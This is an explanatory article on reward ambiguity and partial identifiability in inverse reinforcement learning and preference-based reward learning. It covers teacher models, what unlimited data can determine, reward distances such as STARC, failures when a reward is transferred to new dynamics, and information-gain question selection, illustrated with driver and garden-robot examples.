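# Reducing reward ambiguity: gathering more feedback or assuming more about the teacher

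## What reward ambiguity is and the two ways of reducing it

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what a person wants from what they do or choose, so that it can act accordingly. Engineers use it when a goal is hard to write as a formula, such as grasping an object safely or answering a question politely. The basic difficulty, called reward ambiguity, is that the same behaviour usually fits many different wants.

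A woman driving home from work each evening can stay on the motorway or turn off onto a road along the river, and most evenings she turns off. Perhaps she likes the view, or perhaps she hates queues and the river road happens to be emptier. Someone who watched her for a month could predict tomorrow's trip quite well without knowing which. Her reason matters when a navigation system has to pick a route for her in another city, where the pretty road is the crowded one.

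*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a similar real case. Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Their model had 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application of inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of reward learning that uses observed behaviour.

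### The parts of the problem

Researchers usually describe such a situation as a Markov decision process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard version. The driver moves through states (which junction she is at, how heavy the traffic is) and in each state takes an action, here a turn. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each step from state s through action a to state s′, representing how much she wants that step.

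Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a pleasant stretch of road ten steps away has about a third of the weight of the same stretch now. The return of a trip is the sum of its discounted rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state (in effect, her driving habits), and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

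The learner never sees the reward, only data from a teacher, the person or agent it learns from. Demonstrations are records of states and actions, such as the log of her trips. In a preference comparison, she looks at two routes on a screen and picks one. Companies that train chatbots collect comparisons similarly, by showing people two answers to the same request and recording which one they prefer.

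Getting from either kind of data to a reward takes a teacher model, an assumed rule that links the teacher's reward to their behaviour. Without such a rule her turn onto the river road is no evidence about her wants at all, since for all the learner knows she picks the road she likes least. Most methods, as Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain, use one of three rules. The simplest is that the teacher behaves optimally. A Boltzmann-rational teacher makes mistakes, but chooses better options more often, with a probability that grows exponentially in their value. An entropy-regularised expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. When there are only two options, A and B, the Boltzmann rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

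P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two options, and β is the rationality parameter, which measures how reliably the teacher picks the better one. At β = 0 she picks either option with equal probability, and when β is large she almost never picks the worse one.

### The consistent set and its two inputs

The consistent set contains all reward functions that fit the data, given the teacher model. With limited data, a reward function fits if any mismatch between its predictions and the data is small enough to be due to chance. Changing either the data or the teacher model can change the set.

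Suppose the learner watches the driver on 100 evenings, always in the same traffic, and she takes the river road on 80 of them. If we treat the rest of the trip as a single choice between two roads and assume the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the river road is worth about ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 more to her than the motorway, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.94 to 1.99. After 10,000 evenings at the same rate, the interval narrows to between 1.34 and 1.44.

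The same data give a different estimate if the learner changes its model of the teacher. With β = 2, the same 80% implies an advantage of 0.69 for the river road, half as large as before. If the learner instead assumes that the teacher always chooses optimally, she must be indifferent between the roads because she takes both, so the advantage is exactly zero.

The extra evenings removed sampling uncertainty, which is ambiguity that exists because the data are few and that more data of the same kind removes. They did not reveal her motives. The advantage of 1.39 is the sum of what the view and the lighter traffic are worth to her. She may care only about the view (1.39 and 0) or only about the traffic (0 and 1.39). She may even value the view at 3 and lighter traffic at −1.61, which would mean she prefers heavier traffic. Every pair with the right sum predicts the same 80%, so the learner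 can't tell them apart however long it watches. Ambiguity that remains even with unlimited data of the same kind is called partial identifiability.

Econometricians have kept these two problems apart since Tjalling Koopmans formalised the distinction in 1949. He supposed that the researcher already knows the full probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample could supply, and asked what would remain undetermined. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, illustrates the distinction with a survey that some people do not answer. A larger survey brings in more answers but also more non-respondents, and if nobody knows why they don't answer, the population average stays uncertain at any sample size. Manski writes that more data cannot solve this kind of problem, though better data may ease it.

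For the driver, better data might come from a week of roadworks on the river road. If she still takes that road despite the queue, the view must be worth a good deal to her. The other way to narrow the set is to assume, for example, that nobody prefers a queue to an open road or a dull view to a pretty one. The value of the view then lies between 0 and 1.39. This is an assumption about the reward rather than the teacher, but it carries the same kind of risk, because the set shrinks due to something the learner has taken for granted.

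### How two fields came upon the problem

Stuart Russell observed in 1998 that the problem is ill-posed even when the learner has perfect information about optimal behaviour, according to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. He and Andrew Ng gave the problem its first full treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They used the term "degeneracy" for the problem that this set is very large and some of its members are useless. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere. Every trip then has a return of zero, so all policies are optimal. The zero reward is therefore equally consistent with taking the river road or the motorway, and it is always among the possible solutions, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes.

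Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the rewards that fit. Their algorithm picks one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives, but this choice is not evidence against the other rewards. Rawat and Rust report a later result by Ramachandran and Amir that choosing by the widest margin is the same as finding the most probable reward under a prior belief that most features of the situation carry no weight. The heuristic therefore contained an unstated assumption about the reward.

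A noisy teacher model rules out the zero reward. If both roads were worth nothing, a Boltzmann-rational driver would take each about half the time, but this driver took the river road on 80 evenings out of 100. Other empty explanations survive. Rawat and Rust point out that for an entropy-regularised expert, one can always set the reward of an action to the logarithm of the probability that the teacher takes it. For the driver, this gives −0.22 for the river road and −1.61 for the motorway. This reward fits perfectly, but the same method would fit anyone's habits, whatever their reasons, because it only restates how often they take each action.

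Economists had met the same problem earlier in dynamic discrete choice, the study of how people choose repeatedly among a few options while considering the future. They wanted to know people's rewards because past behaviour is a poor guide to how people will respond to a policy that nobody has tried. Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars very heavily and has hardly varied the tax, so there is little history from which to predict the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust describe, therefore estimated car owners' preferences and used them to compute how owners would behave under other tax rates.

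In the economists' teacher model, the person always takes the best option, but part of the payoff is private (a mood, an errand), so the choices look random to an observer. When the private part follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are the same as those of the entropy-regularised expert. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the two traditions as sharing this choice rule. They also share its ambiguity. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, by Magnac and Thesmar (2002), cites a 1994 work by John Rust for the fact that such models are "generically not identified". *Identification of Discrete Choice Dynamic Programming Models with Nonparametric Distribution of Unobservables* notes that this remains true even when the exact distribution of the private payoffs is known. So even with a complete and correct teacher model,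 many rewards can remain consistent with the person's choices.

Counting the unknowns shows why. In a town with 100 junctions and three possible turns at each, a reward that depends on the junction and the turn consists of 300 unknown numbers. Perfect knowledge of the driver's habits supplies three probabilities per junction, but they must add up to one, so only two per junction are free, or 200 in total. The learner is 100 numbers short, one for each junction. Economists often supply the missing numbers with an "anchor action", an option in every state whose reward they take as known. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives an example of a natural candidate, an outside option whose immediate reward can reasonably be set to zero. Rawat and Rust nevertheless call the assumption "far from innocuous", because if the assumed reward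 is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong too, while the model still reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly.

Comparisons of chatbot answers also leave the reward ambiguous. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts these comparisons using only the difference between two answers' rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer changes none of its predictions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) traces the methods that now train language models on such comparisons back to the choice models that Daniel McFadden and Rust developed in economics. It concludes that these methods can produce useful behaviour but only partially identify the reward behind it.

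### The law of decreasing credibility

Charles Manski, an economist who has worked on partial identification since the late 1980s, summarizes empirical inference as "assumptions + data → conclusions". Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions, but in 2003 he added what he named the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which he repeats in his recent work: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained."

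The driver example fits this pattern. If the learner assumes only that she does not dislike pretty views or open roads, it can infer only that the view is worth between 0 and 1.39 to her. If it assumes that she is indifferent to traffic, it can infer that the view is worth exactly 1.39. The exact value is far more convenient, but few people would believe that she doesn't mind traffic.

The law is imprecise. Manski grants that credibility is subjective and hard to define, and he offers no scale for measuring it. The law also ranks two assumptions clearly only when one implies the other. "She is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2" is stronger than "she is Boltzmann-rational with some β", and so less credible. But neither "she is optimal" nor "she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2" implies the other, so the choice between them has to rest on what people are actually like.

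Not everyone accepts Manski's advice to start with weak assumptions and report the whole range of conclusions they allow. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but later played it down because the resulting error figures were too large to be useful. Builders of reward-learning systems can face a similar problem. A navigation system has to recommend one road, but a consistent set that includes both the driver who loves views and the one who hates queues may leave two to choose from.

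The law describes a dilemma for someone whose data are fixed, which is why more feedback matters. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, adds that richer data, together with better knowledge of the process that produced them, can ease the dilemma, though not remove it entirely. Giving feedback takes the teacher's time, and some kinds of feedback cannot narrow the set any further. An assumption takes no effort to make and does harm only if it is false. No amount of feedback removes the need for assumptions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that every inference from behaviour to reward needs some model of the link between them, and that outside very narrow domains no realistic model of people will be free of error.

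A builder therefore starts with a teacher model, usually a simple one, and has to find out how much ambiguity more data of the same kind could resolve under that model, and whether the intended use depends on the rest. If more answers would help, the builder must decide which questions are worth the teacher's time. If they would not, the builder may be able to observe the teacher in a new environment or ask for a different kind of feedback. The reason to adopt a stronger teacher model is to reduce the ambiguity that remains after that, and anyone who adopts one needs to know the consequences if it is wrong and how to test it.

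## Finding out what more data can settle, and whether the rest matters

Before collecting more data of the same kind, a builder who has settled on a simple teacher model can work out how much ambiguity it would remove. The builder can use Koopmans's method of imagining an unlimited supply of that data and asking which rewards would still fit it. If all of those rewards lead the system to act the same way, the builder doesn't need to narrow them down further.

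### Data as a function of the reward

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that maps a reward R to f(R), everything a teacher with that reward would reveal in unlimited data. For a Boltzmann-rational driver, f(R) is the exact probability of each turn at each junction. For someone who compares routes on a screen, it is the exact probability, for every pair of routes, of picking one over the other.

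If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the two rewards produce data with identical statistics, and no analysis of the data can tell them apart. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* stresses that this limit comes from the model, not from any particular estimator. The function f therefore sorts all possible rewards into groups, and a learner can at most find the group that contains the true one. With unlimited data, that group is the consistent set.

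A group usually contains infinitely many rewards, so Skalse and colleagues describe it by the changes one can make to a reward without altering the data. In the driver example, adding 1 to the value of the view and subtracting 1 from the value of light traffic changed none of her turns. Four kinds of change come up repeatedly, and a robot that delivers parcels across a garden can illustrate them.

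Potential shaping gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. If γ = 0.9 and the potential is 10 in the courtyard and 0 elsewhere, the robot gains 9 on entering the courtyard and loses 10 on leaving it one step later. Discounting reduces that loss to 9, so the gain and loss cancel. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

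Redistribution over successor states changes the rewards of an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average. If a path leaves the robot's wheels muddy half the time, rewards of −2 for muddy wheels and 0 for clean ones have the same average as a reward of −1 in either case.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, as when one counts delay in half-minutes instead of minutes.

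Masking lets the reward of certain steps take any value. For example, the robot cannot get into a locked greenhouse, so the reward for driving inside it may be anything.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling travel, notes that adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless only if the length of a trip is fixed or otherwise controlled. For example, a robot that earns an extra point per step until it makes a delivery does better by taking a longer route. For trips that never end, adding a constant is a special case of potential shaping.

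### What unlimited data determines

Skalse and colleagues worked out what each common kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward, assuming that the teacher model is exactly right and that the learner knows β wherever it appears. In the last two columns, "the same environment" means the same dynamics and discount rate as in training.

| Unlimited data | What stays free | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? | Enough to rank all policies there? |
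|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal teacher who takes every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state | Yes | No, except in trivial cases |
| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational teacher or an entropy-regularised expert | Potential shaping; redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trips | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state; masking of unreachable steps | Yes | Yes |
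| Noisy comparisons of any two pieces of trips | Masking of impossible steps | Yes | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of pieces of trips | Positive scaling and masking of impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero | Not always | Not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trips | At least the same shaping as for noisy comparisons of whole trips, positive scaling and masking of unreachable steps; the full extent is unknown | Not always | Not always |
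| Choices between lotteries over whole trips | The same shaping, positive scaling and masking of unreachable steps | Yes | Yes |

The entry for Boltzmann-rational teachers follows from how they choose actions. The probability of each action depends on its Q-value, the expected return from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. Redistribution doesn't change the Q-value, because a Q-value averages over everything the action might lead to. Potential shaping does change the Q-values, but it lowers those of all the actions in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). This leaves the differences between actions unchanged, and as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* points out, the choice probabilities depend only on those differences. Skalse and colleagues prove that no other changes to the reward leave the choice probabilities the same.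 In the town with 100 junctions, the 100 numbers that the learner lacked are the values of Φ.

An optimal teacher leaves far more open, because her behaviour reveals which actions are best but not by how much. Driving across a flower bed might be one minute worse than going round it or a hundred minutes worse, and she would never do it in either case. Formally, R₂ fits the behaviour of a teacher with reward R₁ if there is some function Ψ of the state such that

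E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state and action,

with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁. Here S′ is the random next state, and Ψ plays the part of a new value function, which gives the best achievable return from each state. One may choose Ψ freely, and may then make each suboptimal action as bad as one likes.

This result assumes that whenever several actions are equally good, the teacher takes each of them some of the time. Ng and Russell could not rule out a reward of zero everywhere, but this assumption does, because all actions would then be equally good and we would see the teacher take every one. Without the assumption, an action that the teacher never takes might still be as good as the ones she does take. Real demonstrations also cover only the states that an optimal teacher visits. Elsewhere, the reward can be almost anything that doesn't make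 leaving her usual route worthwhile.

Comparisons of whole trips can give evidence of whether a teacher would rather start in the courtyard or in the street, which her behaviour can't do if she never chooses where to start. If she compares a trip from the courtyard with a trip from the street, the potentials of the two starting points must be equal. Comparisons of chatbot answers usually lack this advantage, because both answers respond to the same request. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one could add 10 to the reward of every answer about recipes and 50 to the reward of every answer about tax without changing any predictions. This is harmless while the chatbot only chooses among answers to one request, but it means that rewards for different requests can't be meaningfully compared.

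Comparisons between arbitrary pieces of trips pin down the reward almost completely. If a teacher compares a single step with an empty piece, whose return is zero, and picks the step with probability p, its reward is

R = (1/β) ln(p / (1 − p)).

Skalse and colleagues attribute this source's small ambiguity to such flexible comparisons. But people would find it odd to be asked for them, so the entry for whole trips is probably a better guide to what a builder can expect.

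Perhaps the most surprising entries are those for noiseless comparisons, which leave more open than noisy ones. Under the Boltzmann rule, the teacher makes fewer mistakes when the difference in reward is larger, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the difference. A perfect judge reveals only the order, which is not enough to choose a policy when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the robot can take a path that needs 5 minutes or try a gate that is open half the time, where the trip takes 2 minutes if the gate is open and 10 if it is closed. The teacher ranks 2 minutes above 5 and 5 above 10. With rewards of −2, −5 and −10, the gate averages −6 and the robot should take the path. With rewards of −2, −9 and −10, the order is the same but the robot should try the gate. Asking the teacher to choose between lotteries settles such cases, and leaves open only changes to the reward that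 do not affect the ranking of policies.

These results are for environments with finitely many states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for entropy-regularised experts to much more general state and action spaces, with tasks of fixed length. The ambiguity there still consists of potential shaping and arbitrary changes to the reward where the expert never goes.

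### How an unknown β limits the estimate

In practice the learner seldom knows β, and this can matter more than the number of comparisons. Suppose the robot's teacher compares two routes. On route A the robot goes round a flower bed, and on route B it drives across. She picks A in 73 of 100 comparisons. The builder has fixed the unit of reward so that one unit is worth one minute of delay. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

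r_A − r_B = (1/β) ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.9946/β.

With β = 1, having the robot take route A is worth 0.99 minutes to her. The standard error is √(1/73 + 1/27), or 0.23, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 1.44 and is 0.88 wide. More comparisons would narrow it. If she keeps choosing A at the same rate, n comparisons give an interval of width

2 × 1.96 / √(0.73 × 0.27 × n) = 8.83/√n.

Suppose the builder knows only that β lies between 0.5 and 2. Unlimited comparisons would determine the 73% exactly, but the difference could still be anything from 0.50 (at β = 2) to 1.99 (at β = 0.5), a range 1.49 wide. The width from sampling, 8.83/√n, falls to 1.49 at n ≈ 35, so beyond about 35 comparisons the unknown β contributes more width than sampling does.

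| Comparisons | Sampling width at β = 1 | Width from unknown β alone | Range allowing for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 0.12 to 3.48 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 1.49 | 0.28 to 2.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.43 to 2.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 1.49 | 0.48 to 2.08 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.49 | 0.50 to 1.99 |

Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 reduces the full range from 2.59 to 1.60, but more comparisons of the same kind can't bring it below 1.49. This is because only the product of β and the reward difference enters the formula, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* also notes this equivalence for models of route choice.

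A single unknown β is a mild case, since it leaves the ratios between rewards intact. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies teachers whose attention varies from one comparison to the next and who lean towards a default answer when they do not think hard. A separate attention level for each pair acts like a separate β. If these levels are unknown, any reward fits that ranks each compared pair the way the majority of answers does, so we cannot infer how strong the teacher's preferences are. For the robot, any positive advantage of A over B would be consistent with the 73%. If the defaults are unknown too, every reward fits, because defaults can be chosen to explain whatever the reward does not. The paper adds that a larger reward model, a prior belief over rewards or more passively collected answers cannot resolve this. Some restriction is needed to separate reward from attention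 and defaults.

### When leftover ambiguity is harmless

Many of the rewards that remain may be interchangeable for the purpose at hand. Skalse and colleagues describe a use of the reward as a second function, g, which might return an optimal policy or a ranking of several plans. The use tolerates the ambiguity of a data source f if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In words, any two rewards that the data cannot separate give the same result in use.

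Whether the robot's builder needs to know β depends on what the robot will have to decide. If it only chooses between routes A and B as they are, every difference from 0.50 to 1.99 favours A, so the ambiguity is harmless. If repairs add 20 seconds to route A, A is still better under every remaining reward, and if they add three minutes, B is better under all of them. But if they add one minute, the robot should go round the bed when β is below 0.99 and drive across it when β is above that. The unknown scale matters here because the value of a minute is already fixed. If all of the robot's rewards came from the same comparisons, they would grow or shrink together and the scale would not matter.

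The most common use of a learnt reward is to find an optimal policy for the environment in which the learner collected its data. The table shows that every data source except noiseless comparisons is always sufficient for this, provided the teacher model is correct. Potential shaping and redistribution make the learnt reward values quite different from the true ones, but a robot that optimises the learnt values still behaves just as the teacher wants.

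Ranking all policies is more demanding. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that two reward functions produce the same ranking exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. Data from a Boltzmann-rational teacher with a known β therefore determine the full ranking. Data from an optimal teacher do not, unless the environment has only one state and two actions. Skalse (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows this by counting. An optimal teacher can reveal only which available actions are best in each state, so she can reveal only finitely many things, while there are infinitely many possible rankings of policies.

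The ranking matters because training rarely finds the best possible policy and usually produces one that merely scores well. Suppose a robot's best option is to go round a flower bed, waiting for a gardener to open the gate is nearly as good, and driving over the flowers is terrible. A reward may correctly rank going round first but still rank driving over the flowers above waiting. The robot does no damage under this reward if it finds the best route, but it drives over the flowers if it finds only the option the reward ranks second.

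All of this assumes the teacher discounts exponentially, by the factor γᵗ. Many psychologists instead model people as hyperbolic discounters, whose impatience is strongest for short delays. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) found that demonstrations by such teachers generally contain too little information to identify the correct optimal policy. Then even the most tolerant use in the table fails, despite unlimited data and a correct model of the teacher's discounting.

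Other work starts from how the reward will be used and tries to recover only as much of it as that use requires. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a learner that infers another player's reward from that player's responses. Recovering the full reward is impossible even with infinite data, so the learner aims only for the part that matters to the strategic interaction. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* replaces the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how much performance is lost in a given application when the learner picks the wrong member of the consistent set. Builders will often find this more useful than strict tolerance. For example, if the remaining rewards disagree only about routes that differ by a few seconds, the condition fails, but the loss is so small that gathering more feedback would rarely be worthwhile.

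### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Measuring how much the remaining rewards disagree requires a distance between them, but comparing their values directly is misleading. A reward and its double can be far apart even though they rank every policy the same way, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (standardised reward comparison; Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that avoid both problems by first removing differences between rewards that don't affect how they rank policies.

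The calculation has three steps. It begins by replacing each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and redistribution. One way is to pick any policy, such as choosing at random, and let V(s) be its expected return from state s. The representative then assigns to action a in state s the average, over possible next states s′, of

R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′).

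Dividing the result by its overall size removes the effect of positive scaling. The last step is to take an ordinary distance between the two standardised rewards. Skalse's thesis uses half the Euclidean distance, which runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a single choice between three routes has rewards of 3, 1 and −1. Choosing at random gives an average reward of 1, and subtracting it leaves 2, 0 and −2. Dividing this list by its length as a vector, √8, gives 0.71, 0 and −0.71. Doubling the original rewards or adding 10 to each gives the same three numbers, so the distance from the original is 0. Rewards of 3, −1 and 1 keep the first route best but swap the order of the other two, which gives a distance of 0.5. Reversing the sign of the original rewards gives the maximum distance of 1.

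A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. It also limits regret, which is the loss, measured by the true reward, from choosing by another one. Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the learnt one, with J₁ and J₂ the expected returns of a policy under each. If the system moves from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

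where U is a constant and the middle term is the gap between the best and the worst policy. There is a matching lower bound, with a smaller constant, for at least one such pair of policies. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case regret. It doesn't follow that a distance of 0.1 means a loss of 10%, because the constants depend on the environment.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2021) introduced EPIC, the main earlier distance. EPIC removes the effects of potential shaping and scaling but not of redistribution, and it does not depend on the dynamics. It gives an upper limit on the regret of optimal policies, even when the dynamics change. The *STARC* paper objects that this limit grows with the size of the reward values, which can be large even when the best and worst policies hardly differ.

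To compare the measures, Skalse and colleagues generated small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and computed distances for 49,152 pairs of rewards. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, a variant that takes the dynamics into account. The improvement is moderate, and some of it depends on details. Changing how EPIC measures size and distance reduced its correlation to 0.052. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, where the distance had to be estimated from samples, noise inflated the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself to 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The order of the five rewards was still as expected, so such estimates seem better suited to comparing candidates than to certifying that one is close to the truth.

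A builder has no access to the true reward and so cannot measure the distance to it, but can measure the distance between two rewards that both fit the data. A large distance is a warning that the data do not settle something that affects behaviour.

### Why a learnt reward may fail under new dynamics

Much less ambiguity is acceptable in transfer, where a reward is used in an environment other than the one where the system learnt it. The driver's navigation system ran into trouble for this reason in a city where the pretty road was the crowded one. Skalse and colleagues show that a far smaller change of environment can cause the same problem.

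The reason is that redistribution preserves an average, and the average depends on the probabilities of the outcomes. On the muddy path, the wheels got dirty half the time during training, and the teacher's demonstrations fixed the average reward at −1. Workers then drain the path, and the wheels get dirty only one time in ten. A reward of −8.5 for dirty wheels and 6.5 for clean wheels averages −1 in training and 5 on the drained path. A reward of 4 for dirty wheels and −6 for clean wheels also averages −1 in training, but −5 on the drained path. The demonstrations fit both rewards equally well, but the first would send the robot down the drained path at every opportunity and the second would keep it away.

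The theorem generalises this example. Let R₁ be the true reward, and let τ₁ and τ₂ be the dynamics in training and in deployment. For any choice of target values, one for each state and action, some reward R₂ differs from R₁ only by redistribution under τ₁, yet its average under τ₂ equals the target for every state and action whose outcome probabilities have changed. The proof handles each such state and action separately. The rewards of the possible outcomes must satisfy two linear equations, one for the average under τ₁ and one for the average under τ₂. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

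The theorem applies to any data source that redistribution does not affect, including the behaviour of optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised teachers, which depends on the reward only through Q-values. Skalse's thesis restates the result in terms of distance. Whenever the two sets of dynamics differ, even in a single state, the consistent set contains rewards whose STARC distance under the new dynamics is arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. In Skalse's example, when an agent on a slippery grid tries to move right, it slides diagonally two times out of three. One reward function gives positive reward for every kind of move to the right. Another penalises the straight move to the right and compensates with more reward on the diagonals. The two are equivalent on the slippery grid, but on dry ground the agent moves right under the first and left under the second.

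Changing the discount rate causes a similar problem through potential shaping. Suppose the robot can go to its destination directly or through the courtyard, and the teacher discounts at 0.9. Adding 90 to the reward for entering the courtyard and subtracting 100 from the reward for leaving it doesn't change the detour's value to her, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. But a robot that discounts at 0.8 gains 90 − 0.8 × 100 = 10 from the detour. Larger numbers can make this gain outweigh anything else, and the distance again approaches its maximum.

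These results are worst cases, and they are this severe only if rewards can be any size. Suppose the probability of mud rises only from 50% to 51%. To lift the average from −1 to 5, mud must have a reward of 299 and clean wheels one of −301. If the builder assumes that every step is worth between −10 and 10 minutes, the new average must lie between −1.18 and −0.82, and the change hardly matters. Such a limit gives much less protection when the dynamics change a lot, as they did on the drained path.

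The strongest form of the theorem also requires rewards that depend on the successor state. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute across successor states, and the learnt reward is no longer arbitrary under new dynamics. Skalse and colleagues caution that using this simpler form means assuming that what the teacher wants really does depend only on the current state and action. A teacher who dislikes muddy wheels cares about the outcome of an action, so the assumption is false for her unless the learner's description of the state includes the mud.

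Even where the assumption is true, some ambiguity carries over when the dynamics change. Suppose that during training the path leads to the courtyard half the time. With γ = 0.9 and a credit of 10 for the courtyard, potential shaping adds half of 9, or 4.5, to the reward for taking the path, and subtracts 10 from the reward for leaving the courtyard. After discounting, these cancel on average. If the path later leads to the courtyard every time, the robot still gains 4.5 for taking it but now always loses 10 on leaving, which is 9 after discounting. Each trip therefore carries a net penalty of 4.5 that has nothing to do with what the teacher wants. Demonstrations under both sets of dynamics could reveal the difference.

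Noisy comparisons of trips are less vulnerable, because a teacher who sees a trip that ends in mud next to one that doesn't judges the two outcomes separately. If β is known and the discount rate stays the same, the comparisons leave undetermined only the rewards of steps that could not occur in training and a form of potential shaping that is harmless under any dynamics. The robot can therefore rely on the learned reward when mud becomes rarer or more common, but it has no guidance on steps that become possible only when someone unlocks the greenhouse.

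## Choosing which questions to ask the teacher

Some answers shrink the set of consistent reward functions much more than others, so a builder with little of the teacher's time should start with the questions likely to produce them. In active learning, the learner chooses the next question itself. It keeps a probability distribution over reward functions, starting from a prior. It uses this distribution and the teacher model to score each possible question, asks the one with the highest score, and updates the distribution with Bayes' rule. It repeats this process until the teacher's time runs out or the remaining uncertainty no longer matters. When asking for a comparison, the learner chooses the two options, and when asking for a demonstration, it chooses the situation in which the teacher starts.

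### Information gain

The most common score is the expected information gain, which goes back to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. It measures how much the answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward. The uncertainty of a choice between two options, one of which has probability p, is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when the choice is certain. Let p_r be the probability that a teacher with reward r gives a particular one of the two answers. In the form that Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, use, the information gain of a question is

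gain = H(average of p_r) − average of H(p_r),

where both averages are over the learner's current distribution of rewards. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward, because even then the teacher sometimes makes mistakes. Only the difference between them is information about the reward.

Suppose the garden robot needs to learn how much its teacher minds damage to a flower bed. Driving across the whole bed may be as bad to her as 1, 3 or 5 minutes of delay, and the robot considers these three rewards equally likely. It assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. It can ask whether she would rather have it cross the bed or go round, which takes 3 minutes longer. Or it can ask whether she would rather have it go round or cut across one corner, which does a quarter of the damage of crossing the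 whole bed and saves half a minute over going round.

| | Whole bed | Corner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "go round" if crossing costs 1 minute | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| If it costs 3 minutes | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| If it costs 5 minutes | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Average chance | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Entropy of the average | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Average of the entropies | 0.685 | 0.961 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.315 | 0.029 |

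The learner can't predict the answer to either question, but the question about the whole bed is eleven times as informative. The corner matters so little to the teacher that her answer about it would be mostly random, whichever reward she has.

If she answers that the robot should go round the whole bed, Bayes' rule multiplies each reward's probability by the chance of that answer under that reward, then rescales the results. The three probabilities change from a third each to 0.08, 0.33 and 0.59. The same answer about the corner would have changed them only to 0.26, 0.33 and 0.40.

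### From uncertain states to easy questions

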